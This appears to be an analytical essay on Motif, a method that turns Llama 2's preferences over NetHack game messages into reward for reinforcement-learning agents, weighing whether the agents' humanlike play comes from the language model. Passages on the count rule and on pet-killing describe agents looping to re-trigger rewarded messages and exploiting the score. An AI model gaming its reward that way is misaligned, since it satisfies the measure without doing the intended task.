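# Do language-model priors make exploring game agents play more like people?

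## How does a language model's judgment become a NetHack agent's reward?

Motif trains game-playing agents with a reward that comes from a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of human writing. The language model reads short descriptions of game events and picks the more promising ones, and a separate program learns to play by seeking out events of that kind. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues introduced the method in *Motif* (2023; presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024) and tested it on NetHack, a text-based dungeon game that is extremely hard to win. Their agents scored well, and the paper also claims that their behavior was typically "more aligned with human gameplay on NetHack" than that of agents that learned from the game's score.

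That claim has two parts. The first is that Motif's agents should play more like people than agents rewarded only with the game score. The second is that this resemblance comes from the common sense a language model picks up from human writing. The first part could be true without the second. If rewarding any varied set of events produced the same style of play, the agents would still look human, but the language model's common sense would explain little of the resemblance.

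A prior is knowledge or a preference that a player brings to a game before playing it. Mila's *Motif*, a plain-language account from the Quebec research institute where several of the authors worked, gives the example of a key. A person who finds a key in an unfamiliar game already knows that it may open a door and that something new may lie behind the door. An agent that starts without priors has to discover both facts by chance.

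### The game, the software and the score

NetHack dates from 1987. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) describes the hero's task, which is to descend through more than 50 levels, retrieve the Amulet of Yendor, escape with it through five very hard final levels and offer it to a deity. The game generates new levels each time, so nobody can memorize a route. Death is permanent, so a player whose hero dies starts over with a new character. There are some 580 types of monsters and more than 450 types of items. Motif depends on the messages that the game prints after many events to help the player learn what is going on, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens."

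Küttler and colleagues built the NetHack Learning Environment (NLE), research software that lets learning agents play NetHack 3.6.6 with its rules unchanged. At every step, the agent receives the map, the hero's statistics, the inventory and the current message, then chooses one of 93 actions. The NetHack DevTeam (2026) has since released version 5.0.0, a direct descendant of the 3.6 line.

In 2020 Küttler and colleagues proposed counting the NLE as solved once agents could win ten games in a row with randomly chosen characters, which they thought machine learning would not achieve for the foreseeable future. A language model has since met the lower standard of a single win. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won on September 21, 2026, after 37,140 turns, the first win on record for a language-model agent. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent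 Plasticity*, found that Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000 as the model revised its own notes and tools between rounds of games. In both cases the language model chose the moves, whereas Motif's language model never plays.

A separate agent plays the game, and it learns by trial and error through reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent observes the game, acts and receives a number called the reward. Over billions of steps, an algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less than sooner ones.

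Extrinsic reward is reward that the task defines, and three of the NLE's tasks matter here. In the score task the reward is the increase in the game score from one step to the next, a definition that *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still uses. In the staircase task the agent has to find the way down. Klissarov and colleagues used three versions of it, which pay 50 for entering the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon. In the oracle task the agent has to find the Oracle, a character whom the game places somewhere between levels five and nine, and the payment is again 50. (The original NLE tasks paid 100 for the staircase and 1,000 for the Oracle.)

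Early in a game, most of the score comes from killing monsters and going down levels. Gold also counts, as does learning about potions, scrolls and wands. Küttler and colleagues recommended the score as a measure of progress but warned that expert players can win the game while keeping their score as low as possible. A high score is not the same as good play, so an agent could score well in a way that no experienced player would choose.

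An agent also learns little from extrinsic reward that it almost never receives. The agents that Küttler and colleagues trained on the oracle task found the Oracle in only one lucky episode, and an agent that never reaches a goal learns nothing from the reward for reaching it. Researchers therefore add intrinsic reward, which is meant to guide exploration regardless of the reward the task gives. Before Motif, intrinsic reward was usually given for novelty. Random Network Distillation, a widely used example, rewards an agent for reaching situations that still look unfamiliar to it. In NetHack nearly everything looks unfamiliar because every level is new, and Küttler and colleagues doubted that rewarding novelty would help an agent much. Motif instead rewards events that a language model rates as promising.

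### Half a million comparisons

Motif starts with recorded games. Klissarov and colleagues trained a standard NetHack agent on the game score ten times, using a different random seed and a billion steps each time. In each run, they saved 100 games every 100 million steps. They kept about ten million observations from the roughly 10,000 games, then drew 500,000 random pairs of observations and gave a language model the messages from each pair.

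The language model was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. It was instructed to act as an honest judge of good play and progress in NetHack. For each pair, it was prompted to set out what it knew about NetHack and the goal of the game, then analyze the two messages, and finally answer with the first message, the second or neither. If the annotation program found no clear choice in the answer, it prompted the model once more, and it discarded the pair if the retry also failed. When the two messages were identical, the program recorded "neither" without prompting the model.

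This division of labor assumes that judging is often easier than acting. A model that judges messages doesn't need to understand the 93 actions or see the map. The researchers also tried having a language model choose the moves, and that agent made no progress, though they put little effort into its prompt.

Two sample answers in the paper show Llama 2 misreading the game's messages. Given "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." and "It's solid stone.", it preferred the first, explaining that a staircase offers a way deeper into the dungeon. But a staircase up leads back toward the surface. When it compared an empty message with "It's solid stone.", it sensibly answered "neither" but explained that the hero was standing on a stone floor. The game prints "It's solid stone." when the hero bumps into a wall.

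So Llama 2's verdicts look better than the reasoning behind them. Motif uses only the verdicts, and an occasional mistake among half a million of them should do little harm. But a mistake that Llama 2 makes consistently becomes part of the reward.

Even a Motif-only agent, whose sole reward is Motif's intrinsic reward, depends indirectly on the game score. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), whose team includes two of Motif's authors, point out in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* that Motif needs agents trained on the score to collect its messages. Llama 2 could therefore compare only events that those agents had run into.

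### From verdicts to a number

A file of verdicts is not yet a reward. The agent will meet messages that appear in none of the pairs, and it needs a single number for each one. Klissarov and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, a neural network that reads a message character by character and puts out a value *r*. They fitted it so that the values predict Llama 2's verdicts through the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard tool for paired comparisons since 1952:

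$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Here *P* is the predicted probability that Llama 2 prefers message 1 to message 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that message 1 is "You find a hidden door." with a value of 1.2, and message 2 is "It's solid stone." with a value of −0.4. Then $e^{1.2}$ is about 3.32 and $e^{-0.4}$ about 0.67, so *P* is about 3.32/(3.32 + 0.67), or 83%.

Training compares that prediction with the verdict, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave that verdict. If Llama 2 chose the hidden door, the penalty is 0.18 and the values barely change. If it chose the stone, the penalty is 1.78 and training pushes the values toward each other. Zheng and colleagues explain that a verdict of "neither" counts as half a vote for each message. In the example, the penalty for "neither" is 0.98. This penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when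 the two values are equal, so "neither" verdicts also move the values closer together.

Only the gap between the values enters the formula. Values of 11.2 and 9.6 would give the same 83%. The fitted numbers can therefore rank messages but cannot say that any message is good or bad in itself, since they have no natural zero. Klissarov and colleagues supply a zero by subtracting the mean value and dividing by the standard deviation. After that they apply two more rules:

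$$r_{\text{int}} = \begin{cases} r/N^3 & \text{if } r \text{ is at or above the median} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*N* is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. If normalization leaves the two invented values unchanged and the median is near zero, the first hidden-door message gives a reward of 1.2, the second 1.2/8 = 0.15, and the third 1.2/27, or about 0.04. "It's solid stone." gives a reward of zero.

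Dividing by $N^3$ makes the reward for a repeated message shrink quickly. However many hidden doors the agent finds in one game, the total reward for that message can never exceed about 1.44. A new message worth only 0.3 earns twice as much as the second hidden door. The count applies to the exact text, so "You kill the gecko!" still earns its full reward after "You kill the newt!" has stopped earning much. The division is meant to make agents vary what they bring about and not fixate on objects they cannot use. This effect comes from the counting rule and would be there whichever language model had done the judging.

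The median rule is meant to reduce noise from Llama 2's imperfect judgments. It also removes almost all punishment from the reward, so the agent gets no signal for what Llama 2 disliked.

The reward model receives only the message and not the rest of the screen, so it assigns the same value to killing a newt whether the hero is at full health or nearly dead. The agent can learn caution only through reinforcement learning, where dying prevents it from collecting more messages.

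The agent finally trains on a weighted sum of the two kinds of reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \alpha_1 r_{\text{int}} + \alpha_2 r_{\text{ext}}$$

Motif's weight, $\alpha_1$, is 0.1. The extrinsic weight, $\alpha_2$, is 0.1 in the score task and 10 in the others. The Motif-only agent has $\alpha_2$ set to zero, and a combined agent receives both rewards. In the oracle task, reaching the goal adds 10 × 50 = 500 to the total reward, while a first message worth 1.2 adds 0.12. The messages still matter because they arrive from the opening turns, long before an agent has any prospect of reaching the goal.

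In this last stage, the agent trains for two billion steps using the small reward model, without Llama 2. Asking a large language model about every step would be far too slow. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues estimate in the notes to their code that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 takes about 72 GPU hours (totaled across all graphics processors) to annotate 100,000 pairs, or about 360 GPU hours for the full set.

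### What the prompt asks for

Most of the experiments use a prompt with an extra sentence, called a prompt modifier, about what to value. The default modifier begins "Prefer agents that maximize the score in the game" and names three ways to do so: killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs.

Killing monsters and descending deeper account for most of the score early in a game, and gold also counts. The Motif-only agent never receives the score as a number, but the judge behind its reward was given a rough description of the score in words. When such an agent plays well, some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote that description.

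The paper's "zero-knowledge" prompt, which drops the modifier and leaves the rest unchanged, is the fairer test of the language model's own prior. The name is a little misleading, because Llama 2 still has to recall information about NetHack and state the goal, and its instructions still mention good play and progress. But the prompt gives no hint about which events count as progress. Agents trained with it still scored well, though not as well as those trained with the default prompt.

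Leaving out the hints only works if the language model already contains knowledge of the game. When asked about NetHack, Llama 2 correctly described the Amulet of Yendor, the generated levels and permanent death. An older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, called it a first-person shooter. A model that makes this mistake could still apply some general common sense about doors and keys, but little of what players have written about NetHack.

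*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes Motif as distilling a language model's sense of "what looks like progress in NetHack", which accurately reflects the question put to Llama 2. Neither prompt mentions what a human player would do. Any humanlike play would be a by-product, presumably arising because the text Llama 2 learned from reflects how people think about making progress in such games.

### The messages that pay

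One can check what the reward model absorbed by ranking messages by their value. Klissarov and colleagues did this for messages held back from training, using the default prompt. A selection:

| Among the most preferred | Among the least preferred |
|---|---|
| The door opens. | You kick the kitten. The kitten jumps, nimbly evading your kick. |
| You find a hidden passage. | Really attack Sneem? |
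| You descend the stairs. | Unknown command 'M'. |
| You kill the cave spider! | You swap places with your kitten. |
| It's a wall. | A glowing potion is too hot to drink. |

Much of this is what a sensible newcomer to the game might say. Exploration, combat and descent rank high, while low-ranked actions include kicking one's own pet and attacking Sneem, who is one of the game's other characters rather than a monster. Some entries are odd. "It's a wall." reports no achievement, and swapping places with a kitten just means the hero walked past a friendly pet. The paper also reports that Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages, a bias with no connection to the game.

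Under Motif's reward, messages in the left column earn the agent a reward, while those in the right column fall below the median and earn nothing. An agent that kicks its kitten is therefore not penalized; it only misses the reward it could have earned in that time. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold, which is meant to remove noise, also discards meaningful information at the bottom of the ranking.

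The doors are the most interesting entries. The game score does not reward opening a door, which is useful only for what may be on the other side. Motif rewards the agent as soon as the door opens, before it has found anything. The Motif paper calls this anticipatory reward. It helps with credit assignment, the long-standing problem in reinforcement learning of working out which of many earlier actions deserve credit for a later success. A score-trained agent that opens a door, crosses a room, finds a staircase and descends is rewarded only at the end, and it needs a great many games to connect that reward with the door. Motif rewards the agent immediately for opening the door and again for descending.

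In this respect the reward resembles a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. An agent ordinarily has to learn these estimates from its own experience, but Llama 2's judgments provide a crude version in advance, drawn from text.

Klissarov and colleagues present this as a human trait, citing 2006 work in which Andrea Thomaz and colleagues observed people giving anticipatory rewards to a learning agent. The parallel is real, but it concerns how people teach and offers little evidence about how they play. It also depends on the assumption that a learner who opens a door will go through it. Motif gives an agent the same reward for the message "The door opens." whether the agent then walks into the next room or turns around and leaves.

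## How does the resulting play differ from score-maximizing play?

Rewarding an agent for opening doors does not determine what it does afterward, so Klissarov and colleagues compared how three agents played: the score-trained agent, the Motif-only agent and the combined agent. All three build on the same learning program, which a team called Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 released as open-source software during a NetHack competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). Because the agents share this program, differences in their play should come mainly from the reward.

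### What the three agents do

The score-trained agent heads down the stairs as fast as it can because each new level immediately adds points and may hold gold. But monsters get tougher with depth, and a hero grows stronger mainly by killing monsters to gain experience levels. Klissarov and colleagues explain in their plain-language account that the agent runs into monsters too strong for its experience level.

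The Motif-only agent kills more monsters, reaches a higher experience level and lives longer. The paper describes its behavior as "tailored for survival" and closer to a player's. The combined agent also fights well, but it uses that strength to descend the dungeon. It dies sooner than the Motif-only agent but finishes with more gold and a higher score.

The size of these differences is harder to judge. The score results are averages over ten training runs per agent, with standard deviations, but the styles are compared in a single chart of several measures, and the text around it gives no figures, number of runs or margin of error. The measures also overlap, because an agent that lives longer has more time to kill monsters, and killing monsters raises its experience level. The differences in survival, kills and experience level could therefore largely be one difference. The number of kills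 per thousand turns would distinguish a better fighter from an agent that only survives longer, but the text doesn't give it.

Küttler and colleagues had earlier seen a similar dive with a different learning algorithm. They trained a monk, one of the game's character types, on the score. It reached dungeon level 5.4 on average with an experience level of only 3.2, in games that lasted about 930 steps. Other rewards also sent agents down. Monks rewarded for collecting gold reached dungeon level 4.2, and monks rewarded for uncovering new parts of the map reached dungeon level 5.3 with an experience level of 2.2. Basic learners may go down fast whenever the levels below hold more of whatever earns them a reward.

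Putting off experience levels can make sense. Küttler and colleagues point out that some human players do this on purpose, because a stronger hero attracts stronger monsters.

Agents trained without a language model can also live long. Küttler and colleagues trained a valkyrie, one of the easier characters to play, by rewarding it for eating. It lasted 1,713 steps on average, compared with 908 for a valkyrie trained on the score. But it barely left the first level, and it scored 75 points, compared with 573 for the score-trained valkyrie. The Motif-only agent is more interesting because it lives long and also fights and scores.

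### Why the Motif-only agent scores more

The Motif-only agent plays a more sensible game and still earns a higher score than the agent trained on the score. The combined agent earns more than either. The Motif-only agent also goes down the stairs. In the tasks that require reaching the third or fourth level, Klissarov and colleagues found that agents with only Motif's reward made significant progress, while agents with only the task's own reward never succeeded.

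The Motif-only agent avoids a short-sighted way of collecting points, which is to take the stairs at once. Fighting weak monsters near the surface earns more in the end, because the agent grows stronger and can go on collecting points for much longer. But an agent loses a lot of fights before it gets good at them, while it gets points for the stairs as soon as it finds them. An algorithm that values sooner rewards above later ones can therefore easily learn to take the stairs instead of fighting.

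Motif's reward probably makes fighting easier to learn. Its most preferred messages include "You hit the gnome lord!" as well as reports of kills, so the agent can earn reward for landing a blow before the monster dies, whereas the score rewards only the kill. Klissarov and colleagues did not test how much this matters, but the reward for hitting would work like the anticipatory reward for opening a door.

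The combined agent scored highest when its two rewards had roughly equal weights in training. As the weight on the score rose further, the agent's score tended to fall, until it did no better than the score-trained agent.

Whether maximizing NetHack's score leads to diving into the dungeon depends on the learner as well as the score. Some people who set out to maximize it have chosen the opposite strategy. In the 2021 competition, no bot came close to winning the game, so the median score decided the ranking, and the starting character changed from game to game. Hambro and colleagues found that some teams deliberately kept their bots on the top levels, where weak characters had a better chance of surviving. Some bots also ended a game early once they had reached a certain score. The organizers regretted that many teams had raised their scores at the expense of progress into the dungeon.

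Score-maximizing play can therefore take different styles. One kind of training produced the rush downstairs, but an agent better at maximizing the same score might well play cautiously. When Motif's agents look more sensible than the score-trained agent, it is partly because the score-trained agent is bad at maximizing the score.

### How safe is "safe"?

The Motif team wrote in its online announcement that the agents play quite conservatively and go deeper only when it is safe. A NetHack player objected that "safe" is a very relative term in this game. The player agreed that exploring a level before leaving it is a good idea, at least for anyone who isn't playing for speed. But a hero cannot stay on the first level indefinitely, because an occasional goblin or lichen corpse is not enough food to prevent starvation.

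Klissarov accepted the point. He replied that Motif's agent does tend to go down some levels, but less aggressively than the baseline, which descends fast, gets surrounded and dies. He suggested that, in that sense, the agent plays a bit more safely given its abilities.

The evidence supports only this narrower claim, which compares two agents without implying that either knows when a descent is safe. One agent could descend later than the other because it finds more to do on the way.

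The competition results also support the player's warning about food. Staying near the surface protects a hero from strong monsters only for a while, and many of the bots died after fainting from hunger. Hambro and colleagues thought that confining bots to the top levels had likely contributed, since a bot that doesn't explore can easily run out of food.

### The killing of the pet

By default, a NetHack hero starts with a pet, usually a kitten or a little dog. According to NetHack Wiki's *Pet*, the pet can fight hostile monsters, reveal cursed items by avoiding them and help the hero rob a shop. It can also eat corpses the hero wanted and get in the way of shots. A hero who kills it loses some Luck and 15 points of alignment, the game's running record of the hero's conduct.

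Klissarov and colleagues remark that most people would not kill the pet unless the game forced them to. Their score-trained agent killed it in 99.4% of games (±0.63), and their Motif-only agent in 33.4% (±25.14).

The paper gives two reasons why the score encourages killing the pet. The hero earns points for the kill, and a living pet would later kill monsters that the hero could have killed for points. According to NetHack Wiki, the game does not attribute a pet's kills to the hero. The pet's help in later fights should make it worth keeping, but an agent that rushes downstairs and dies early may get little of that help. Killing the pet would then be short-sighted in the same way as the dive, because the agent gives up more points later for a few now.

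The agent has probably learned to attack its pet in the opening turns of the game, given the figure of 99.4%. Starting pets are weak, and a falling rock, a jackal or even a newt can kill them. They also stay behind when the hero takes the stairs, unless they are standing next to the hero. An agent in a hurry should otherwise lose many pets in these ways before killing them. Few of the deaths are likely to be accidents, because a hero who walks into a pet usually swaps places with it.

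The Motif-only figure is much less precise. The paper does not explain what the ± means here, but in its main experiments it is the standard deviation over ten training runs. If that also holds for the pets, the standard error of the average is 25.14 divided by the square root of ten, or about 8 percentage points. The 66-point gap between the two agents is far too large to be chance. Individual runs must have varied widely, because the range within one standard deviation of the average is 8% to 59%. Some Motif-only agents probably left the pet alone in nearly every game, while others killed it in more than half.

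The leading bots in the 2021 competition also pursued the score, and none of them seems to have come near 99.4%. Hambro and colleagues counted pet killings in up to 12,288 games for each of eight top entries. One neural-network entry killed its pet in 6,128 games, about half its total if it completed all 12,288. The other seven killed their pets in between zero and 1,441 games. AutoAscend, the best bot that ran on hand-written rules, killed its pet in 530 games despite a rule against using ranged weapons when a pet stood in the way.

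These bots had different characters and action sets from Motif's agents, and people had programmed much of their behavior, so the comparison is loose. Still, it shows that an agent can pursue the score more successfully than most without killing its pet in every game.

### Value, incentive or skill?

Klissarov and colleagues present the agent's treatment of its pet as evidence that Motif's reward captures a human intuition, which would mean the agent has inherited something like a value from Llama 2. Two more mundane explanations are that the agent may have lost the incentive the score gave it, or that it may be a more skillful player whose games look more sensible in general. The paper does not test these explanations against each other, so we can only infer which is most likely from how the reward works.

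The reward makes it hard to argue that the agent inherited a value from Llama 2. Llama 2 gives kicking a kitten a low rating, but the median threshold prevents that rating from reaching the agent as a penalty. The rating may not even reflect concern for the animal, since Llama 2 also gives a low rating to harmlessly swapping places with the kitten.

The loss of an incentive to kill the pet fits the numbers better. Killing the pet earns points under the score, while kicking it earns nothing under Motif's reward, and an agent with nothing to gain from the pet will mostly spend its time on other things. The spread of results also supports this explanation. The score-trained runs barely differ, as expected if the score rewards the same act in all of them. The Motif-only runs differ widely, although they all relied on the same Llama 2 judgments. If Motif's reward barely depends on what happens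 to the pet, chance differences in training could determine how each agent treats it.

The reward may slightly encourage killing the pet, though. The paper's lists of the most and least preferred messages contain no report of a pet's death, but reports of other deaths, such as "You kill the newt!", rank near the top. A reward model that processes text character by character might well give a message about killing a kitten a similar value. That would help explain why the Motif-only agent still kills its pet in a third of games.

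Küttler and colleagues provide indirect evidence that incentives alone can change how an agent treats its pet. In one of their tasks, the agent earned its reward only by reaching the stairs with the pet next to it. Their monk succeeded in 62% of games, and in 74% when it also received a reward for novelty. These agents were trained without a language model and kept their pets alive and close because doing so earned them reward.

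Llama 2 still plays a part in the incentive explanation. A model that rated all violence highly would have kept rewarding attacks on the pet, and messages about such attacks do rank higher when the prompt asks for combat. Under the default prompt, Llama 2 distinguished between fighting monsters and kicking kittens, which may have removed the incentive to attack the pet. If so, the language model's prior mattered because it withheld a reward, which is a much weaker effect than teaching an agent to protect its pet.

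Skill seems to explain less. A strong fighter has less need of the few points from killing a kitten, and it lives longer, so it can benefit more from the pet's help. But a longer life also gives it more time to kill the pet. The better bots in the competition did not spare their pets more often. The top neural entry killed its pet in 1,441 games and the fourth-placed one in 155. Among the bots with hand-written rules, the winner killed its pet in 530 games and the fourth-placed bot in none.

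It would help to measure how often two other kinds of agent kill their pets. The combined agent has the score's incentive to kill its pet and the fighting skill that comes with Motif's reward. If it does so in nearly every game, skill cannot be what protects the pet, and any inherited value is too weak to outweigh a few points. A random or novelty-seeking agent has no reason to kill the pet or to spare it. If it also killed its pet in about a third of games, human values would not be needed to explain the Motif-only figure.

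Klissarov and colleagues report neither measurement, although they trained several novelty-seeking agents for other comparisons. Küttler and colleagues also trained agents with a novelty reward but give no pet-kill rate for them, and the competition's count includes no agent that acts at random or seeks only novelty. Küttler and colleagues found that agents rewarded only for novelty made no significant progress through the dungeon, so a low pet-kill rate might only mean that these agents are too weak to kill their pets. Klissarov and colleagues have released their code and annotated messages, so another team could retrain the agents and count the pets they kill.

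## How much of the difference comes from the language model?

Motif's reward depends on Llama 2's knowledge, but also on the messages that NetHack's developers wrote, the advice in the prompt, the rule that shrinks the reward for repeats, and the recorded games that supplied the messages. Any of these other factors could improve an agent's play. Several experiments that remove or replace one factor at a time suggest that the language model matters less for performance than the Motif paper implies, at least when a person has already written down what the agent should aim for.

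### Paying for every message

NetHack prints a message on only 10% to 20% of screens, and its developers chose which events deserved one. An agent that sought out messages would therefore already be following human judgment about what a player should notice. To test how much this matters, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with a reward of 1 for every message, whatever its content. They describe this agent as Motif without the language model, so they presumably kept the division by $N^3$. If so, the agent earns the most reward by triggering as many different messages as possible.

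They also trained agents on three novelty rewards: Random Network Distillation (RND), NovelD, and E3B. NovelD builds on RND and also counts what the agent has already seen in the current game. E3B learns which features of the game matter for the agent's actions and rewards situations where those features look unusual.

None of the four was competitive with Motif. In the score task, none significantly improved on the score-trained agent, and in the oracle task, none made meaningful progress. Some helped in reaching the fourth level, but only when combined with the task's own reward. The text doesn't name them, but it reports that RND never succeeded there and that NovelD and E3B were no better than RND, which suggests that the agent rewarded for every message was among those that helped. If so, the messages alone contain some useful guidance.

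RND, which rewards novelty, also ended with a higher success rate than Motif in one comparison, although Motif learned faster. This was the easiest staircase task, where the agent only has to reach the second level. Finding a single staircase mostly requires exploring the level, which a novelty reward is well suited to encourage.

Of the four, the agent rewarded for every message provides the most direct test of the language model, because the novelty rewards differ from Motif in many other ways. The test still has two weaknesses. First, Klissarov and colleagues list the range of reward strengths they tried for each novelty reward, but none for this agent. Second, rewarding every message removes Motif's selectivity along with Llama 2's knowledge. Motif rewards only the higher-scoring half of messages, while this agent also earns reward for "You miss it." and "Unknown command 'M'." The paper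 doesn't include a reward model trained on randomly shuffled verdicts, which would have stayed selective without any knowledge of the game.

### When repeats keep paying

When Klissarov and colleagues removed the count rule in the score task, so that a message earned the same reward every time it appeared, Motif failed.

The failure began with Llama 2's judgments, which encouraged the agent to seek out armor and weapons. NetHack players collect these because wearing and wielding them makes the hero stronger. But the score task leaves out the actions for using such items, so the agent could never benefit. It still kept earning reward for trying, and it ended up in endless loops.

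"You see here a runed dagger." is among the most preferred messages, and an agent could presumably make it reappear by stepping off the dagger and back on. If the message had a value of 1.2 (an invented figure), the total reward for a thousand repeats would be 1,200 without the count rule and about 1.44 with it.

A person wants the dagger to fight with, but pursuing it is pointless for an agent that cannot choose a weapon and use it. The prompt doesn't list the agent's actions, so Llama 2 could not take the missing ones into account. Klissarov and colleagues had a similar problem with food, because the software's eat action didn't work on most of the items the hero carried. They changed the software so that a certain key makes the hero eat a random item. For armor and weapons, they relied on the count rule to stop the agent from pursuing them.

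Some of the apparent curiosity of Motif's agents therefore comes from the count rule, which is simple arithmetic. A language model can supply this preference for variety if it is used differently than in Motif. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) dropped the count rule. They showed pairs of short sequences of play to the language model, with a prompt that steered it away from repetitive ones. The resulting agents performed about as well as agents with the count rule.

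This worked only when the language model kept judging new experience as the agent trained and the reward depended on earlier events as well as the current observation. Performance collapsed when the judgments came from a fixed set collected in advance, and it could be just as poor when the reward depended only on the current observation. The original Motif uses a fixed set of judgments and a reward model that reads one message at a time, so it needs the count rule.

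### The recorded games and the long messages

Motif's success may also come from the recorded games. Agents trained on the score played those games, so even the Motif-only agent could have benefited indirectly from the score.

Klissarov and colleagues checked how much the quality and variety of these games matter. In one test they discarded every pair with a message from a game that had scored above a limit, which they lowered from 1,300 points to 400. In the other they removed the best and worst games, from 5% at each end up to 35%. They then trained combined agents with the resulting rewards. Performance fell only slightly with a limit of 700 points or with 25% removed from each end, which left about 100,000 pairs. It broke down completely with a limit of 400 points and with 35% removed from each end.

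So Motif doesn't need recordings of good play. The recordings also contain no actions for the agent to copy, and Motif's agents sometimes scored twice as much as the agents that made the recordings. The breakdown is harder to interpret because the cuts reduce the number of pairs as well as their variety, since a pair is kept only if both of its messages are. Cutting 35% from each end keeps the middle 30% of the messages but only about 9% of the pairs, or about 45,000. Training on a random 45,000 pairs from the full set would show whether the breakdown came from less variety or just from less data.

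None of these cuts removes the score's influence, because every recording still comes from an agent trained on the score. Removing it would require a system that collects its own messages.

Llama 2's bias toward longer messages is another problem, because it alone might make an agent trained on the model's judgments look bold and active. NetHack often puts several events on one line, as in "You hit the black naga hatchling! The black naga hatchling bites!" A judge that favored long messages would therefore tend to reward eventful turns, including fights, even without any knowledge of the game.

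Message length may explain part of the ranking, but not all of it. Of the 16 least preferred messages that the paper lists, five have 12 characters or fewer, such as "Thump!" and "It yowls." Only one of the most preferred messages is that short. But the longest message in either list, which begins "This time I shall let thee off with a spanking", is also among the least preferred. Training an agent on message length alone would be an easy way to find out how much the length bias contributes, but nobody seems to have done it.

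### ONI judges the agent's own experience

Zheng and colleagues first posted a system called ONI in 2024 and published it in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2025. ONI learns the reward without the recorded games, while the agent is learning to play. As messages appear in the agent's own games, ONI sends them to a language model on a separate machine, newest first, and uses the answers to update the reward.

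The games run faster than the language model can label them. ONI runs 480 copies of NetHack at once, at up to 30,000 steps per second, and the language model typically labels no more than 0.04% of the agent's observations. Over a full training run of two billion steps, that is still about 810,000 labeled messages.

Zheng and colleagues built three versions of the reward, all of which divide by $N^3$ as Motif does. In the retrieval version, the language model labels each message as helpful or unhelpful, and the labels are stored in a table. Helpful messages score 1, and all others, including those not yet labeled, score 0. In the classification version, a small neural network learns to predict the labels, so it can also reward new messages that resemble helpful ones. The ranking version compares pairs of messages, as Motif does.

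They trained each agent five times. The classification version matched Motif on the score task and on reaching the third and fourth levels. It did well on the oracle task too, though not as well as Motif. For these tasks, then, the recordings from score-trained agents seem to be convenient but not necessary.

The simpler rewards also did surprisingly well. The retrieval version often came close to the classification version, and ranking brought no significant gain over classification. An agent may not need Motif's finely graded values this early in the game, since a yes or no for each message works about as well. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because agents see only a small fraction of NetHack's messages at this stage. When they kept only one label in a hundred, the classification version performed about as well as before, but the retrieval version did much worse.

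Good judgments from the language model can be of little use if the rest of the system handles them badly. In one test, Zheng and colleagues stored each distinct message only once before drawing pairs for the ranking version, and the agent failed to learn. There were about 70,000 distinct messages, so the blank one, which the agent encounters constantly, hardly ever appeared in a comparison. They think this made the reward model estimate the blank message's value badly. Keeping the duplicates fixed the problem.

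ONI removes the influence of the recorded games but relies on more human advice than Motif does, so it does not show what a language model contributes without that advice. The prompt for the retrieval and classification versions repeats Motif's advice about monsters, gold and stairs, then adds four worked examples. For instance, the prompt labels killing a goblin and gaining a level as extremely helpful, and a closed door as neutral.

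### Word vectors do almost as well

The most troublesome result for Motif comes from ELLM-BoW ("bag of words"), an ONI baseline that doesn't use the kind of language model that Motif and ONI rely on. It adapts ELLM, a 2023 method in which a language model suggests goals and the agent earns reward for events that resemble them. ELLM needs the language model for every observation, which is impractical over billions of steps, so Zheng and colleagues built a version that needs much less computation.

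ELLM-BoW represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that an older program called FastText has learned from large amounts of text. Words used in similar ways have similar vectors. The method adds up the vectors of all the words in a message to get *m*, does the same for a sentence describing the goal to get *g*, and measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

$$r = \frac{1}{N^3} \cdot \frac{m \cdot g}{\lVert m \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert}$$

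The second fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Adding vectors ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same value. The goal sentence is the advice from Motif's default prompt.

This crude reward matched or came close to Motif and ONI across the tasks. Without the division by $N^3$, its success rate was zero in all three tasks where Zheng and colleagues tested this change. Success in those tasks therefore depended on the count rule, whereas replacing the language model with word vectors made little difference.

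ELLM-BoW contains some human knowledge, because FastText learned its vectors from human writing and people wrote the goal sentence. But it has no knowledge of NetHack and can't work out what a sentence means. It gives a high value to "You kill the newt!" because the words resemble those in the advice. That is apparently enough in the early levels, where the advice covers most of the ways to make progress. It isn't enough for more complicated instructions, because ELLM-BoW can't distinguish two goals that use the same words but have opposite meanings.

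Word vectors need a goal sentence to compare the messages with. Llama 2 did fairly well with the zero-knowledge prompt, which leaves out the advice, so it could infer much of that advice on its own. Once someone has supplied the advice, a simple measure of word similarity may capture most of its benefit.

One result that fits less well comes from the 2024 follow-up, in which Klissarov and colleagues compared several ways of getting a reward from a language model. Rewards based on the similarity between an observation and a goal description did worst overall. However, they used a small sentence encoder, whereas ELLM-BoW adds up word vectors, and they averaged results over web tasks, word puzzles and robot control as well as NetHack. The count rule might also explain part of the gap, if their similarity reward didn't include one.

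The other is the failure of the agent rewarded for every message. If crude word matching works so well, one might expect that agent to do better. Perhaps a slight preference for the right messages is enough to make the difference, or perhaps the reward was badly tuned. Testing both rewards in the same setup would help settle this, but Zheng and colleagues didn't include the agent rewarded for every message among their baselines.

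### Does a bigger judge help?

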